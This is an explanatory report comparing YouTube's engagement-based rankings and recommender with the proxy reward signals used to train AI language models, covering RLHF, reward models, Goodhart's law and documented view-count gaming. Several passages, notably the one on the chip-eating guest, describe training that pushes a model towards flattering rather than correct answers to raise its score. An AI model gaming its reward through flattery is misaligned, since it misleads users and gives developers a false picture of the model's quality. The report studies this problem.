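# Engagement ranking on video platforms and what it shows about AI training signals

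## How rankings and AI training both rely on proxy metrics

A video platform cannot observe whether a video was worth watching. Viewers often decide that some time afterwards, and hardly any of them report it. The platform can count how many times people opened the video, so it ranks videos with more views higher. The view count is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. YouTube ranked videos by such counts from its early years, and promoters and creators learned to produce the reactions it counted.

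Companies that train AI systems have a similar problem. They want accurate and useful answers but cannot check most of them one by one, so they train on something easier to record, such as which of two answers a person preferred or whether a user pressed a thumbs-up button.

### Engagement signals and ranking scores

Engagement signals are recorded user reactions, such as views, clicks, comments, likes, shares and minutes watched. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on users' moment-to-moment actions, and explains why platforms settled on it. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. These goals don't help a program choose the next item for one person, because nobody can trace that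 choice to its effect months later. But engagement data is available immediately for every item shown.

YouTube researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more records of watching. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the most plentiful signals require the least effort from users, so they reflect impulse more than considered judgement.

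To put videos in order, a platform has to turn several signals into one number, the ranking score. The usual method is a weighted sum. Gizmodo printed a simplified version from a TikTok document that the New York Times had reviewed:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P and E as a model's predictions of what a given user will do with a given video, and V as the value the company sets on each action.

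The values a company assigns to likes and comments can change which video ranks first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking video A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, while for video B the chances are 4% and 5%. If the company values a comment the same as a like, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. If it values a comment at five likes, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.29, so B comes first even though the viewer and the videos are the same. The formula Facebook introduced in 2018 counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation.

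### Public lists and recommenders

A platform can use its scores to build one public list for everyone or a separate selection for each person. YouTube's early Most Viewed list, which showed the videos with the most views in a day or week, was public. So was Trending, which ran from December 2015 to July 2025 and showed everyone in a country the same list of rising videos. Anyone can look up a video's place on a public list, and if the list ranks by views alone, a promoter also knows exactly which number to raise.

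A recommender is a learned system that picks videos for each viewer, on the homepage and beside a playing video. YouTube says its own began in 2008, when the site still ranked videos by popularity on a single page. The company's account calls that page "Trending", but the list launched under that name came seven years later. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos would find sport and music there because those had the most views. Few people watched the videos on the page, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites.

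Recommenders predict how a viewer will react to a video from how similar viewers reacted to similar videos. Two viewers count as similar mainly because they reacted to the same videos in the past. The software first cuts the library down to a few hundred candidates. It then predicts the viewer's reaction to each, sorts them by predicted engagement, and adjusts the order, for instance to keep one channel from filling the page.

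The distinction matters for gaming, which means raising a metric without raising what it is meant to measure. On a most-viewed list, a thousand undetected bought views add exactly a thousand to a video's count. In a recommender, the same views become a thousand entries in the behavioural record. Their effect depends on which accounts they came from and what else those accounts watched, and the promoter has no public rank to check. Evidence about one system is therefore of limited use for understanding the other.

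### Training an AI model on a reward signal

A recommender predicts how people will react to existing videos and selects among them. AI training goes further by changing the model that produces the output.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to continue text by training on a vast body of writing. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning, which depends on a reward signal, a number used during training to rate the model's output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them according to its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The company combines several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Their relative weights shape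 the model's final behaviour, much as the value assigned to a comment decided whether video A or video B ranked higher.

For some tasks, the reward can come from a direct check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such tasks with social conversation, where the objective is ambiguous and subjective. For conversation, developers rely on human judgement, and the standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces RLHF to Christiano and colleagues, who trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from human comparisons in 2017, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who applied it to language models in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

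1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. People repeat this over a large set of prompts.
3. Developers train a reward model, usually another language model, to predict those choices. It gives any answer a single score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the first model towards higher scores. A penalty limits how far it can drift from its starting point.
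5. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the new model's answers, refine the reward model and go round again.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recommends asking people to compare two answers because they are inconsistent when they score answers with numbers. The reward model saves money because it can score answers that no person will read.

The third step has a compact mathematical form. If a person preferred answer y to answer y′ for prompt x, training lowers the quantity

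−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the person prefers y. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for y gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Because only differences matter, a score of 4.2 is meaningful only in relation to the scores of other answers.

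The 2025 survey calls the finished reward model a "proxy for human preference". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the human comparisons used to train that model as noisy, partial observations of some underlying notion of desirable behaviour, which may differ from person to person. Training therefore directly optimises a score that approximates annotators' choices, which are themselves an imperfect measure of what the developers care about, the worth of the answer.

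*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two newer methods. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human labelling but makes the outcome depend on the quality of the principles. Both methods still train on a substitute for what the developers want.

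Annotators follow guidelines and judge answers deliberately. Ordinary users mostly leave behavioral traces, and some companies train on those too. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's reply. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the team assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They call such reactions "practical proxies" for satisfaction, citing a correlation. New users whose first-day ratio of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is decent evidence that hearts are associated with coming back, but it doesn't show whether the people who came back were better off for it.

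Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, worked on chatbot characters that run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and their stated goal was engagement itself. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. To help select training examples, they also used one model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and another that predicted a thumbs-up. Predicting whether a user will keep chatting is very similar to predicting whether a viewer will keep watching, as a recommender does.

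### Goodhart's law and two ways for a proxy to fail

The general worry about such arrangements is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart. His *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper dating from 1975, examined the problems that followed a 1971 change in British monetary policy. The Bank of England had found a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and used it to argue for giving up direct controls on bank credit. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better rates, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred. Goodhart later described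 the "law" as a jocular footnote. It does not specify how fast or how far a measure will deteriorate, and theorists have since written formal versions that try to.

It also covers two different failures. In one, somebody fakes the signal. For example, a program can open a video ten thousand times and raise the view count by ten thousand, though nobody has watched. Fake engagement can also come from hired accounts, or from people who don't know that a site is counting them. A platform that can identify the false entries can delete them. Training on user reactions has the same weakness, and Han and colleagues warn that feedback from real users is occasionally adversarial.

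In the other failure, the signal is real but no longer tracks what people value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host sees this and refills the bowl. The host is right that the guest ate the chips, but the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

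Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each item, the deliberate side wants to continue with probability q; otherwise it is done and gains nothing more from the session. The impulsive side continues with probability p, whatever the deliberate side wants. If q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average. Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1, so those ten items bring a net gain of 10. Once the user is done, impulse adds p/(1 − p) further items on average, and the user loses 1 on each. At p = 0.5, there is one extra item, for a session of 11 and a net gain of 9. At p = 0.9, there are nine extra items, for a session of 19 and a net gain of only 1, yet a platform that measures satisfaction by session length would count this as a great success. At p = 0.95, the session is a net loss, and a user who can foresee this stops visiting.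 The model thus reproduces a familiar pattern in which engagement rises steadily until heavy users quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only at its users' welfare, so their result doesn't depend on greed. They also stress that plenty of content is like salad, in that users are glad to be given more. A platform may be unable to tell from behaviour alone whether it is serving this kind of content, so it needs another source of information. YouTube reached a similar conclusion about minutes watched and began asking viewers to rate videos in surveys.

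In AI training, the counterpart of the chip-eating guest is a person who chooses a flattering answer over a correct one because they sincerely prefer it. The reward model accurately predicts this choice, and training then produces more flattery. Removing bots from the data doesn't prevent this, because the choice comes from a real person.

Some cases are borderline, such as misleading thumbnails. Their makers want to raise clicks without making a better video, but the clicks come from real people. These clicks belong with the real but misleading signals, because auditors would find nothing wrong with the accounts that clicked.

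On video platforms, promoters and creators push up the metrics, usually on purpose. In AI training, this can happen without anyone intending it, because the training procedure itself favours whatever raises the score. Can video rankings still show what happens when developers train AI on approval or usage? The evidence from video consists of YouTube's own statements, documented cases of gaming, outside measurements and experiments. It is thinner for Trending than for the Most Viewed list, video suggestions and music records. The evidence from AI consists of theoretical results about optimising a proxy, experiments on models trained for approval or engagement, and incidents in released products and public model rankings.

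## What YouTube said it ranked videos by

YouTube explained Trending in short lists of signals, which it gave to reporters or posted on help pages. It explained the recommender in blog posts and conference papers, and in February 2026 an executive answered questions about it in a Los Angeles court. These accounts are good evidence of what the company announced and when, but weaker evidence of how much each signal counted, because outsiders could not compare the descriptions with the software. An admission that could hurt the company, such as one about a sudden fall in views, deserves more trust than a general assurance that it gives viewers value.

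### The signals behind Trending

YouTube (2015) announced Trending in a blog post dated 9 December 2015 in its archive. The company said Trending would show the videos that people "watch, share, and talk about" but gave no formula. In the same post, YouTube said it had chosen its top videos of the year, a separate annual list, by the time people spent watching, sharing, commenting, liking "and more".

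A YouTube spokesperson first described the signals for Trending itself to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Gesenhues reported in *YouTube's New Trending Tab Shows Videos As They Go Viral* that an algorithm tracked comments, views, novelty and external references, which are links to a video or embedded copies of it on other sites. Two of these four signals, comments and external references, could come from people who had not watched the video.

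Even then, the signals did not fully determine the list. Southern noted in *YouTube Introduces a ‘Trending’ Tab, Surfacing Viral Videos in Real Time* that YouTube's own review of the year was pinned at the top, though it may not have been the most viral video at that moment. Southern also cited VentureBeat's report that staff might remove particularly explicit videos by hand.

A year later, people were asking why product announcements, film trailers and possible advertisements appeared on Trending. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Us On YouTube's Trending Algorithm* (2016) reproduces the answer a member of YouTube's community team posted on the help forum on 5 December 2016. She wrote that many factors decided the order, including how fast views were growing and where they came from. She also said that YouTube treated all channels equally and took no payment for a place. She did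 not mention comments, but she named only two of the factors, so comments may still have been one of them.

YouTube later gave a longer list on its help page for Trending:

- view count
- how quickly the video is gaining views, which YouTube called its "temperature"
- where views are coming from, including outside YouTube
- the age of the video
- how the video performs compared with other recent uploads from the same channel

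This version of the page covers Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, so it dates from the 2020s. A member of YouTube's creator strategy team listed the same five signals in a video, according to Search Engine Journal's *3 Myths About YouTube Trending Debunked*.

Comparing a video with its channel's other uploads makes the same number of views count for more on a small channel than on a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small channel usually gets 10,000 views in a day and a large one gets 2 million. If each uploads a video that gets 500,000, the small channel gets 50 times its usual number and the large one gets a quarter of its own. The Most Viewed list would have treated the two videos as equal, while this signal favours the small channel's video. YouTube warned on the help page that the day's most viewed video might not be number one on Trending.

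Comments are not among the five signals. YouTube may have stopped using them, or it may still use them without naming them, since it introduced the list with "including (but not limited to)". The wording about outside sites also changed. In 2015 the spokesperson mentioned external references, while the help page lists views that come from outside YouTube. Links that nobody follows would count as external references but bring no views. YouTube published nothing that shows whether it changed the software or only the description.

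YouTube never published weights for any of these signals, though weights can decide which video ranks first, as they did for videos A and B. Without them, a creator who knew all five Trending signals could not calculate whether faster growth in views would make up for a lower total, and a researcher could not check whether a particular video deserved its rank.

### Filters, staff and a quota

Some of the rules for Trending had little to do with engagement. YouTube excluded views from its own advertisements, so a promoter could not buy a place by advertising a video. It also filtered out videos with excessive profanity, violence or mature content and videos that disparaged other people, and it aimed to avoid misleading or sensational ones.

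On the help page, YouTube described staff as a final filter "in the US and other locales". This seems to have been different in early 2018. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Blamed Its "System"* reported that no humans chose the videos on the Trending list, and that a "human-trained algorithm" considered each video's view count, growth in views and age. The article was about a video that reached first place on Trending in February 2018. The video claimed that David Hogg, a 17-year-old survivor of a Florida school shooting, was an actor. A HuffPost reporter pointed it out at 9:43 a.m., and YouTube said around noon that it had taken the video down.

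The two accounts can both be true. YouTube may have added the staff check after the Hogg video, or it may have distinguished between choosing videos and removing them, which would also fit the 2015 report. YouTube gave no date for the arrangement on the help page.

YouTube said its system had misclassified the Hogg video because the video contained footage from an authoritative news source. The system was therefore taking into account where footage came from, and this affected what could appear on Trending. None of YouTube's published lists of signals includes this one.

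According to the help page, YouTube also ensured that at least half the videos on Trending in most major markets came from people who primarily made content for YouTube. This quota was compatible with its promise not to favour specific creators, because it favoured a whole class of them. Tubefilter's *YouTube replaces Trending tab with charts* (2025) describes long-running complaints from top creators about the list, which tended to feature more K-pop than creator content. Not every creator objected to this; in 2020, Hank Green argued that established media brought a broader variety of viewers to the site.

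The quota and the filters could keep a video with strong engagement off Trending, or let a video in ahead of one with a higher score. Anyone who tries to infer the formula from the published list has to allow for these effects.

### Retirement and replacement

In July 2025 YouTube announced that it would remove the Trending page. The company said that when the page launched, a single list of viral videos could capture what everyone was talking about, but that trends now consisted of many videos made by many fandoms. It said viewers found these trends through recommendations, search suggestions, Shorts and comments. It also said visits to the page had fallen significantly, "especially over the last five years", but gave no figures.

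YouTube may have caused part of the decline itself. Tubefilter reports that it began to phase the tab out in 2020 by removing it on mobile devices. Social Media Today suggested another motive, that personal recommendations keep people scrolling better than a separate page does, but this was the outlet's own interpretation. YouTube did not mention manipulation among its reasons, so the tab's retirement is not evidence that gaming had made the list useless.

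Sources disagree about the Trending page's last day. Android Authority (2025) gave 21 July as the date for its removal on all platforms, Storyboard18's *YouTube retires Trending Page after nearly a decade* (2025) gave 22 July, and Goncalves and Ng's *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)* gave 1 July, the day after their data collection ended.

YouTube replaced Trending with charts for particular categories. When it announced the change, the charts covered trending music videos, weekly top podcasts and trending film trailers, and a separate page continued to list trending gaming videos. The charts are still public and still the same for everyone in a country. YouTube lists the same five signals for them as before, plus the video's topic. It updates the charts about every 30 minutes, compared with about every 15 for Trending, and still excludes views from advertisements. It no longer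 mentions the staff check or the quota for YouTube creators, and it describes the charts as generated automatically from the signals.

### The recommender moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube has written much more about the recommender. Cristos Goodrow, its vice-president of engineering, gave the fullest public account in a 2021 blog post. YouTube first ranked videos by clicks, reasoning that people don't click on something they don't want to watch. By 2011 it had learned that a click doesn't mean someone watched the video. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks on several promising thumbnails, but finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

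In 2012 the company added watch time to its ranking signals. YouTube reports that views immediately fell by 20%. It kept the change, which is fair evidence that it was willing to sacrifice one public metric for another. The drop doesn't show that viewers were better off. Goodrow did not say how many of the lost views came from deceptive videos and how many from short ones that people had enjoyed, and gave no matching figure for satisfaction.

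A radio interview from soon after the change supports the account written nine years later. The programme had recently covered the "reply girls", uploaders who drew clicks with their thumbnails, and YouTube contacted it to explain what the company was doing about irrelevant videos. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that YouTube had reordered its recommendations to favour videos that people watched over those they only clicked on. He said the company had been working on the change since the previous year and had not made it only in response to people gaming the system. He said the new ranking used both the time people spent on a video and the percentage they finished. He compared the old method to a shop assistant who recommends the camera that most people buy, and the new one to asking customers afterwards how they liked the camera.

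The comparison to a customer's opinion overstates what watch time measures, because minutes watched are another form of behaviour rather than a judgement. YouTube asked viewers for their opinions only when it added surveys.

### How the 2016 model learned to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) is the best-known technical account of this period. YouTube has since replaced the main parts of the system it describes, but the paper shows precisely how a company can turn a preference for watch time into a training target.

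Each training example was an impression, meaning one occasion on which YouTube showed a video to a viewer, who then clicked or did not. An ordinary model of this kind, a logistic regression, learns the odds of a click, or clicks divided by non-clicks. Covington and colleagues weighted the clicks. According to *Video Recommednation*, a set of notes on the paper, each clicked impression counted in proportion to the time the viewer then spent watching, and each unclicked one counted once. With N impressions, k clicks and Tᵢ minutes watched after click i, the model therefore learns

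odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k).

The expected watch time per impression is the same sum divided by N. When clicks are rare, N − k is almost equal to N, so the odds closely approximate the expected watch time.

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. The first gets 20 clicks, and each viewer watches for five minutes. The weighted model gives it odds of 100/980, or 0.102, close to the true average of 0.100 minutes watched per impression. The second has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but each viewer leaves after half a minute. Its odds are 50/900, or 0.056, close to the true average of 0.050. Ranking by clicks would put the second video far ahead, but the weighted model scores the first nearly twice as high.

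To rank videos for a viewer, the model calculated e^(Wx + b), where x represents the features of the viewer and the video, and W and b are numbers learned in training. In logistic regression this expression is the odds, so it could be used directly as a score. *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) says the original paper left the reason unclear, and derives it from Bayes' rule. Weighting the clicks by w multiplies the prior probability of a click by w and barely changes the other terms, so the odds also grow by a factor of about w.

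The team tested the model on pairs of impressions shown to the same viewer, one clicked and one not. If the unclicked video got the higher score, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of the paper, reports that wider and deeper networks improved the results and that the model beat earlier linear and tree-based methods at predicting watch time.

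Predicting watch time more accurately does not make it a better proxy. Suppose a third video in the example also gets 20 clicks, but its answer is padded to 12 minutes, and viewers watch all of it and regret doing so. The formula has no term for regret, so the video's odds are 240/980, or 0.245, more than double those of the first video.

### Surveys, predicted satisfaction and overrides

Goodrow conceded this point in 2021. "Not all watchtime is equal," he wrote, and mentioned staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks those who give a low or high rating to explain why. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards valued watch time.

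Most people don't answer a survey about most of what they watch, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would give. YouTube tests the model by comparing its predictions with real answers kept out of the training data. This is a sensible test for people who answer surveys, but it can't show whether the predictions are right for people who never do. Those people may value what they watch differently, for instance if heavy late-night viewers tend to close the survey. So valued watch time is mostly a predicted proxy, much like a reward model's score in AI training.

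According to the same post, the importance of other signals depends on the person. If someone shares every video they watch, including ones they rate one or two stars, the recommender gives little weight to their shares. Goodrow used this to explain why YouTube could not simply publish a formula. The explanation is reasonable, but the company could have described typical weights and did not.

YouTube also overrides viewer satisfaction for some subjects. It doesn't want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if viewers are very satisfied with it. Human evaluators rate news and information videos for accuracy, reputation and expertise, and a model uses their ratings to score videos across the site. The recommender promotes videos with high scores and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules. After YouTube began these demotions in 2019, the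 time people in the United States spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

One of Goodrow's figures counts against the claim that engagement always favours bad content. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid content on people's homepages and took steps to demote it. Demoting salacious or tabloid-type content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits. If this is right, the recommender had been choosing videos that reduced watch time, which it was supposed to increase. Tabloid videos may get the next click or hold viewers for a few minutes but make them come back less. YouTube did not report how many viewers took part, how it defined the content or how uncertain the estimate was, and it had an interest in publicising the result, so the figure is best treated as a plausible counterexample.

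Goodrow's other argument is weaker. He wrote that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. An average over all uploads includes many videos that hardly anyone saw, so we can learn little from it about the most successful flat-Earth videos, which are the ones a recommender would pick.

### What YouTube's engineers have published since

More recent papers describe a system designed to optimize for satisfaction, but they leave out important parts of how satisfaction is defined. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how YouTube combines its predictions about clicks and watch time into a final order. YouTube previously used a hand-designed formula and searched automatically for the best settings. The researchers replaced this method with a small neural network, first on the page where people watch a video and then on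 the homepage and in Shorts.

The new method ranks a video by

[p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × lift.

Here p(click) is the chance that a viewer who looks at the video clicks on it, and p(leave) is the chance that they abandon the list at that point. Lift is the future reward YouTube expects if they click, minus what it expects if they leave. Suppose two videos each have a 10% chance of a click and the same lift, but 5% of viewers leave at the first and 20% at the second. The fraction is 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so the first scores twice as high. The method also assigns a value to leaving, because a viewer who abandons one page may return through another.

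The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches". Secondary objectives act as constraints, and the software adjusts their weights during training to keep a minimum correlation between the ranking and each of them, so YouTube has no permanent set of weights it could publish. Wu and colleagues do not name the secondary objectives, and they refer to an earlier paper for the exact measure of satisfaction.

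In live tests, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding the terms for clicking and leaving raised it by a further 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). Both gains are small, and YouTube defines and measures the metric itself.

He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, whose co-authors include Goodrow, adapted Google's Gemini language model to propose videos. The model reads a viewer's history and generates short codes that stand for videos, much as a chatbot generates words. Its training still starts from clicks. For each clicked video, the team minimises

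−r(user, video) × log P(code of the video, given the viewer's history),

so that a click with a larger reward r has more influence. To save computing costs, they choose training examples according to r and then weight the chosen ones equally. They call r a "handcrafted reward signal" and do not give the recipe, beyond saying in a later experiment that they selected examples using engagement and satisfaction signals.

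He and colleagues compared the new model's suggestions with those of YouTube's best existing model for proposing videos. For long videos, the click rate was 1.42 times as high and viewers watched 1.32 times as large a share of each video, but they spent only 0.72 times as long on each view. This is probably because the new model suggested shorter videos. YouTube put the model into production, which it would not have done if it were simply maximising minutes per view. In the live test, the four key metrics were engaged users, click rate, views and satisfaction. For long videos, views rose by 0.80% and satisfaction by 0.06%, and for Shorts both rose by 0.39%. The paper doesn't report the change in total watch time, so it can't establish that YouTube has stopped caring about it.

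The most recent paper, *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026), describes the same division of labour. In the system it describes, a large "User Engagement Model" predicts reactions such as clicks, saves, likes, dismissals and watch time. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward, uses these predictions to choose what to show or whether to send a notification. The paper does not specify the reward.

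Zhang and colleagues' own contribution was to train the model to predict combinations of reactions. In their example, a viewer clicks with a probability of 0.2 and saves with a probability of 0.1. The chance of both would be 0.02 if the two were independent, but it is 0.05. A click makes a save less likely for some videos, because people want to watch them once, and more likely for others, because people expect to return. They report better accuracy and user satisfaction in notifications, on the homepage and beside playing videos. The recommender still relies on engagement signals, but YouTube now judges which of them are worth having through an undisclosed reward.

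### Company goals in the 2026 court cases

Lawsuits over social media addiction have brought out internal YouTube documents, and the clearest goal in them is company-wide. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, reported that in 2013 YouTube set itself a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. This goal fits the watch-time model that YouTube's engineers published in 2016, and together they make a strong case that watch time was a central target in those years.

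Goodrow defended the goal in court as a measure of value to users. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he testified, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026), and added that the company would see endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations. His position makes sense if satisfied viewers return and watch more, as the tabloid result suggests they sometimes do. But a company that measures success in hours has little reason to notice when watch time no longer reflects satisfaction. A plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price.

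*YouTube* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, collects exhibits from a related federal case. It prints short extracts under the group's own headlines, so the context of each document matters. In the most relevant exhibit, a 2019 strategy paper, teams that included search and recommendations wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve digital wellbeing. This is direct evidence that staff saw a conflict between a usage goal and users' interests, but the extract doesn't state how the recommender should resolve it.

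The line "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction" comes from a 2012 email with review notes on an app for creators, not from a specification for ranking videos. In a 2018 document, researchers at the company listed autoplay and recommendations among "tricks to encourage binge-watching". A 2024 draft on teenagers' wellbeing identified two main problems: recommendations of low-quality content that could normalise unhealthy beliefs, and long, unintended viewing that displaced sleep and time with friends. By then YouTube had been publicly describing valued watch time for at least three years. The draft suggests that, at least in the view of the staff responsible, the newer signals had not solved the problem for teenagers.

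None of the exhibits that Tech Oversight quotes contains a ranking formula or identifies the quantity that the recommender maximises. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal in July 2026.

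## How promoters and creators produced the signals

Nobody outside YouTube knew how it weighted its signals, but promoters did not need to know this to influence the early public lists. The Most Viewed list ranked videos by their public view counts, and a similar list ranked them by comments. Creators also found ways onto the front page and into the suggestions beside playing videos, though these placements were harder to predict. Most documented cases of gaming involve one of these systems or YouTube's music records. The documented problems with Trending are one well-known failure and a few complaints.

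### A marketer's methods for the Most Viewed list

The fullest account of gaming the rankings comes from Dan Ackerman Greenberg, a Stanford graduate student and co-founder of Comotion Group, a marketing firm that sold this as a service. In a guest post on the technology blog TechCrunch on 24 November 2007, he described how the firm made its clients' videos popular. Bhargava, who discussed the post on a blog of the advertising agency Ogilvy, noted that the firm promised not to charge clients if it could not get them at least 100,000 views. A place on the day's Most Viewed list was especially useful because people who browsed the list would add more views.

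The firm paid bloggers to post embedded copies of its videos. Greenberg admitted that this "sounds a little bit like cheating" but said it broke no rules, according to Common Craft's *A Sickening Review of Viral Video Tactics*. On forums, the firm opened threads around a video and sometimes posted back and forth from several accounts to start a conversation.

A blog reader who pressed play was a real viewer, and the payment affected only how that person found the video. The fake forum conversations could also attract real viewers. On a list ranked by views, a link helped only if people followed it. Trending used external references themselves as a signal, but Greenberg's post came eight years before that list and is not evidence that anyone bought links to get onto it.

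The firm also staged arguments in the comments. Will Video for Food's *How to Bust Cheats in Viral Video* explains that the controversy could move a video up the list of most commented videos. Nalts, the YouTube creator who writes the blog, considered staged arguments and fake titles cheating, but found some of Greenberg's other advice interesting. For example, Greenberg gave a client's videos unique tags, the keywords that uploaders attach to a video, so that YouTube would suggest the client's other videos beside the one playing.

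Greenberg edited videos with the thumbnail in mind. At the time, YouTube let uploaders choose a thumbnail from three frames, taken 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the video. An editor who put an attractive picture at the exact midpoint could use it to advertise the whole video, whatever the rest contained. Vice's *The Reply Girl Subverts YouTube and Scores Cash with Boobs* repeats an anecdote about uploaders who inserted one second of sexual imagery at the right moment.

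YouTube (2008) announced in December that software would choose the three thumbnail frames, so uploaders could no longer aim at a fixed point in the video. It also warned against using misleading titles, tags and descriptions to game view counts, and said it would demote sexually suggestive and profane videos on the Most Viewed list. After that, the list no longer depended on views alone. The effect was probably small, because in tests YouTube demoted only several videos a day out of the thousands on its browsing pages. YouTube later let uploaders choose their own thumbnails, which made misleading ones easier to use again.

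A new video had about 48 hours to reach the day's Most Viewed list, and another method got around this limit. Greenberg advised clients with several videos to release them all at once, so that an interested viewer could watch the next one immediately. But the firm could promote only some of them within the first two days, so it deleted a video and uploaded it again to restart the 48 hours. The video lost its existing views, but views from earlier days didn't count toward the list.

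Greenberg claimed that six videos drew 6 million views, about 10,000 comments and more than 200 blog posts, and that each video reached the day's top five. That is about 1.7 comments per thousand views, compared with the one per thousand he said was usual. At the usual rate, the videos would have received 6,000 comments. Even if staff had written all the other 4,000, that would average fewer than 700 comments per video, compared with an average of a million views.

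An outsider could hardly have spotted the staged comments from the ratio of comments to views, because that ratio varies far more between honest videos than the staged comments would have changed it. Nalts reported 200 to 300 comments on videos with 10,000 to 30,000 views, or roughly ten per thousand. He advised clients to be suspicious of a video with many views and very few comments, a reasonable check for bought views, but staged comments would make such a video look more normal. He also suggested checking the commenters themselves, since a fake account usually has few views, no videos of its own and an incomplete profile.

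These figures come from Greenberg, a marketer who was advertising his own firm. MarketingProfs' *When Your Video Isn't Viral* reports his broader claim of 20 million views for around 90 videos in three months and says it may or may not be true. Greenberg did not name the clients. If the claim is true, the videos averaged about 220,000 views, so the six with a million each were probably among his best. VideoNuze's *Rigging Viral Video Success at YouTube* says his follow-up post left it unclear whether the firm had used all the tactics. The methods are more credible than the results, because YouTube warned uploaders about misleading titles and tags and confirmed how it had chosen thumbnails.

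Some creators raised their own counts without using bloggers, forum accounts or viewers. O'Reilly's *Utubedrama.com and Trevor Rieger* describes a YouTuber who caught other users automatically refreshing their own videos and took screenshots over time as evidence.

### Bots on the front page

By 2009, creators were paying companies for automated views in the hope of reaching YouTube's front page, where a popular new video could win many more viewers. They also had a growing financial motive, because from May 2011 YouTube paid its partners, the creators who shared its advertising revenue, according to how many ads people saw on their videos. In *Inside YouTube's bot scandal*, Eördögh, who covered YouTube for the internet culture news site the Daily Dot, pointed out that undetected bots could therefore cheat advertisers as well as other creators.

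In August 2011 a prominent YouTuber called Whiteboy7thst accused rivals of using bots to get onto the front page, but he did not prove it. He pointed to videos that people had supposedly marked as favourites up to three times as often as they had watched them. Eördögh's *Bots aren't YouTube's favorite* reported that a Google representative confirmed a bug was making the site display view counts that were far too low, which could explain the strange ratios without any bots.

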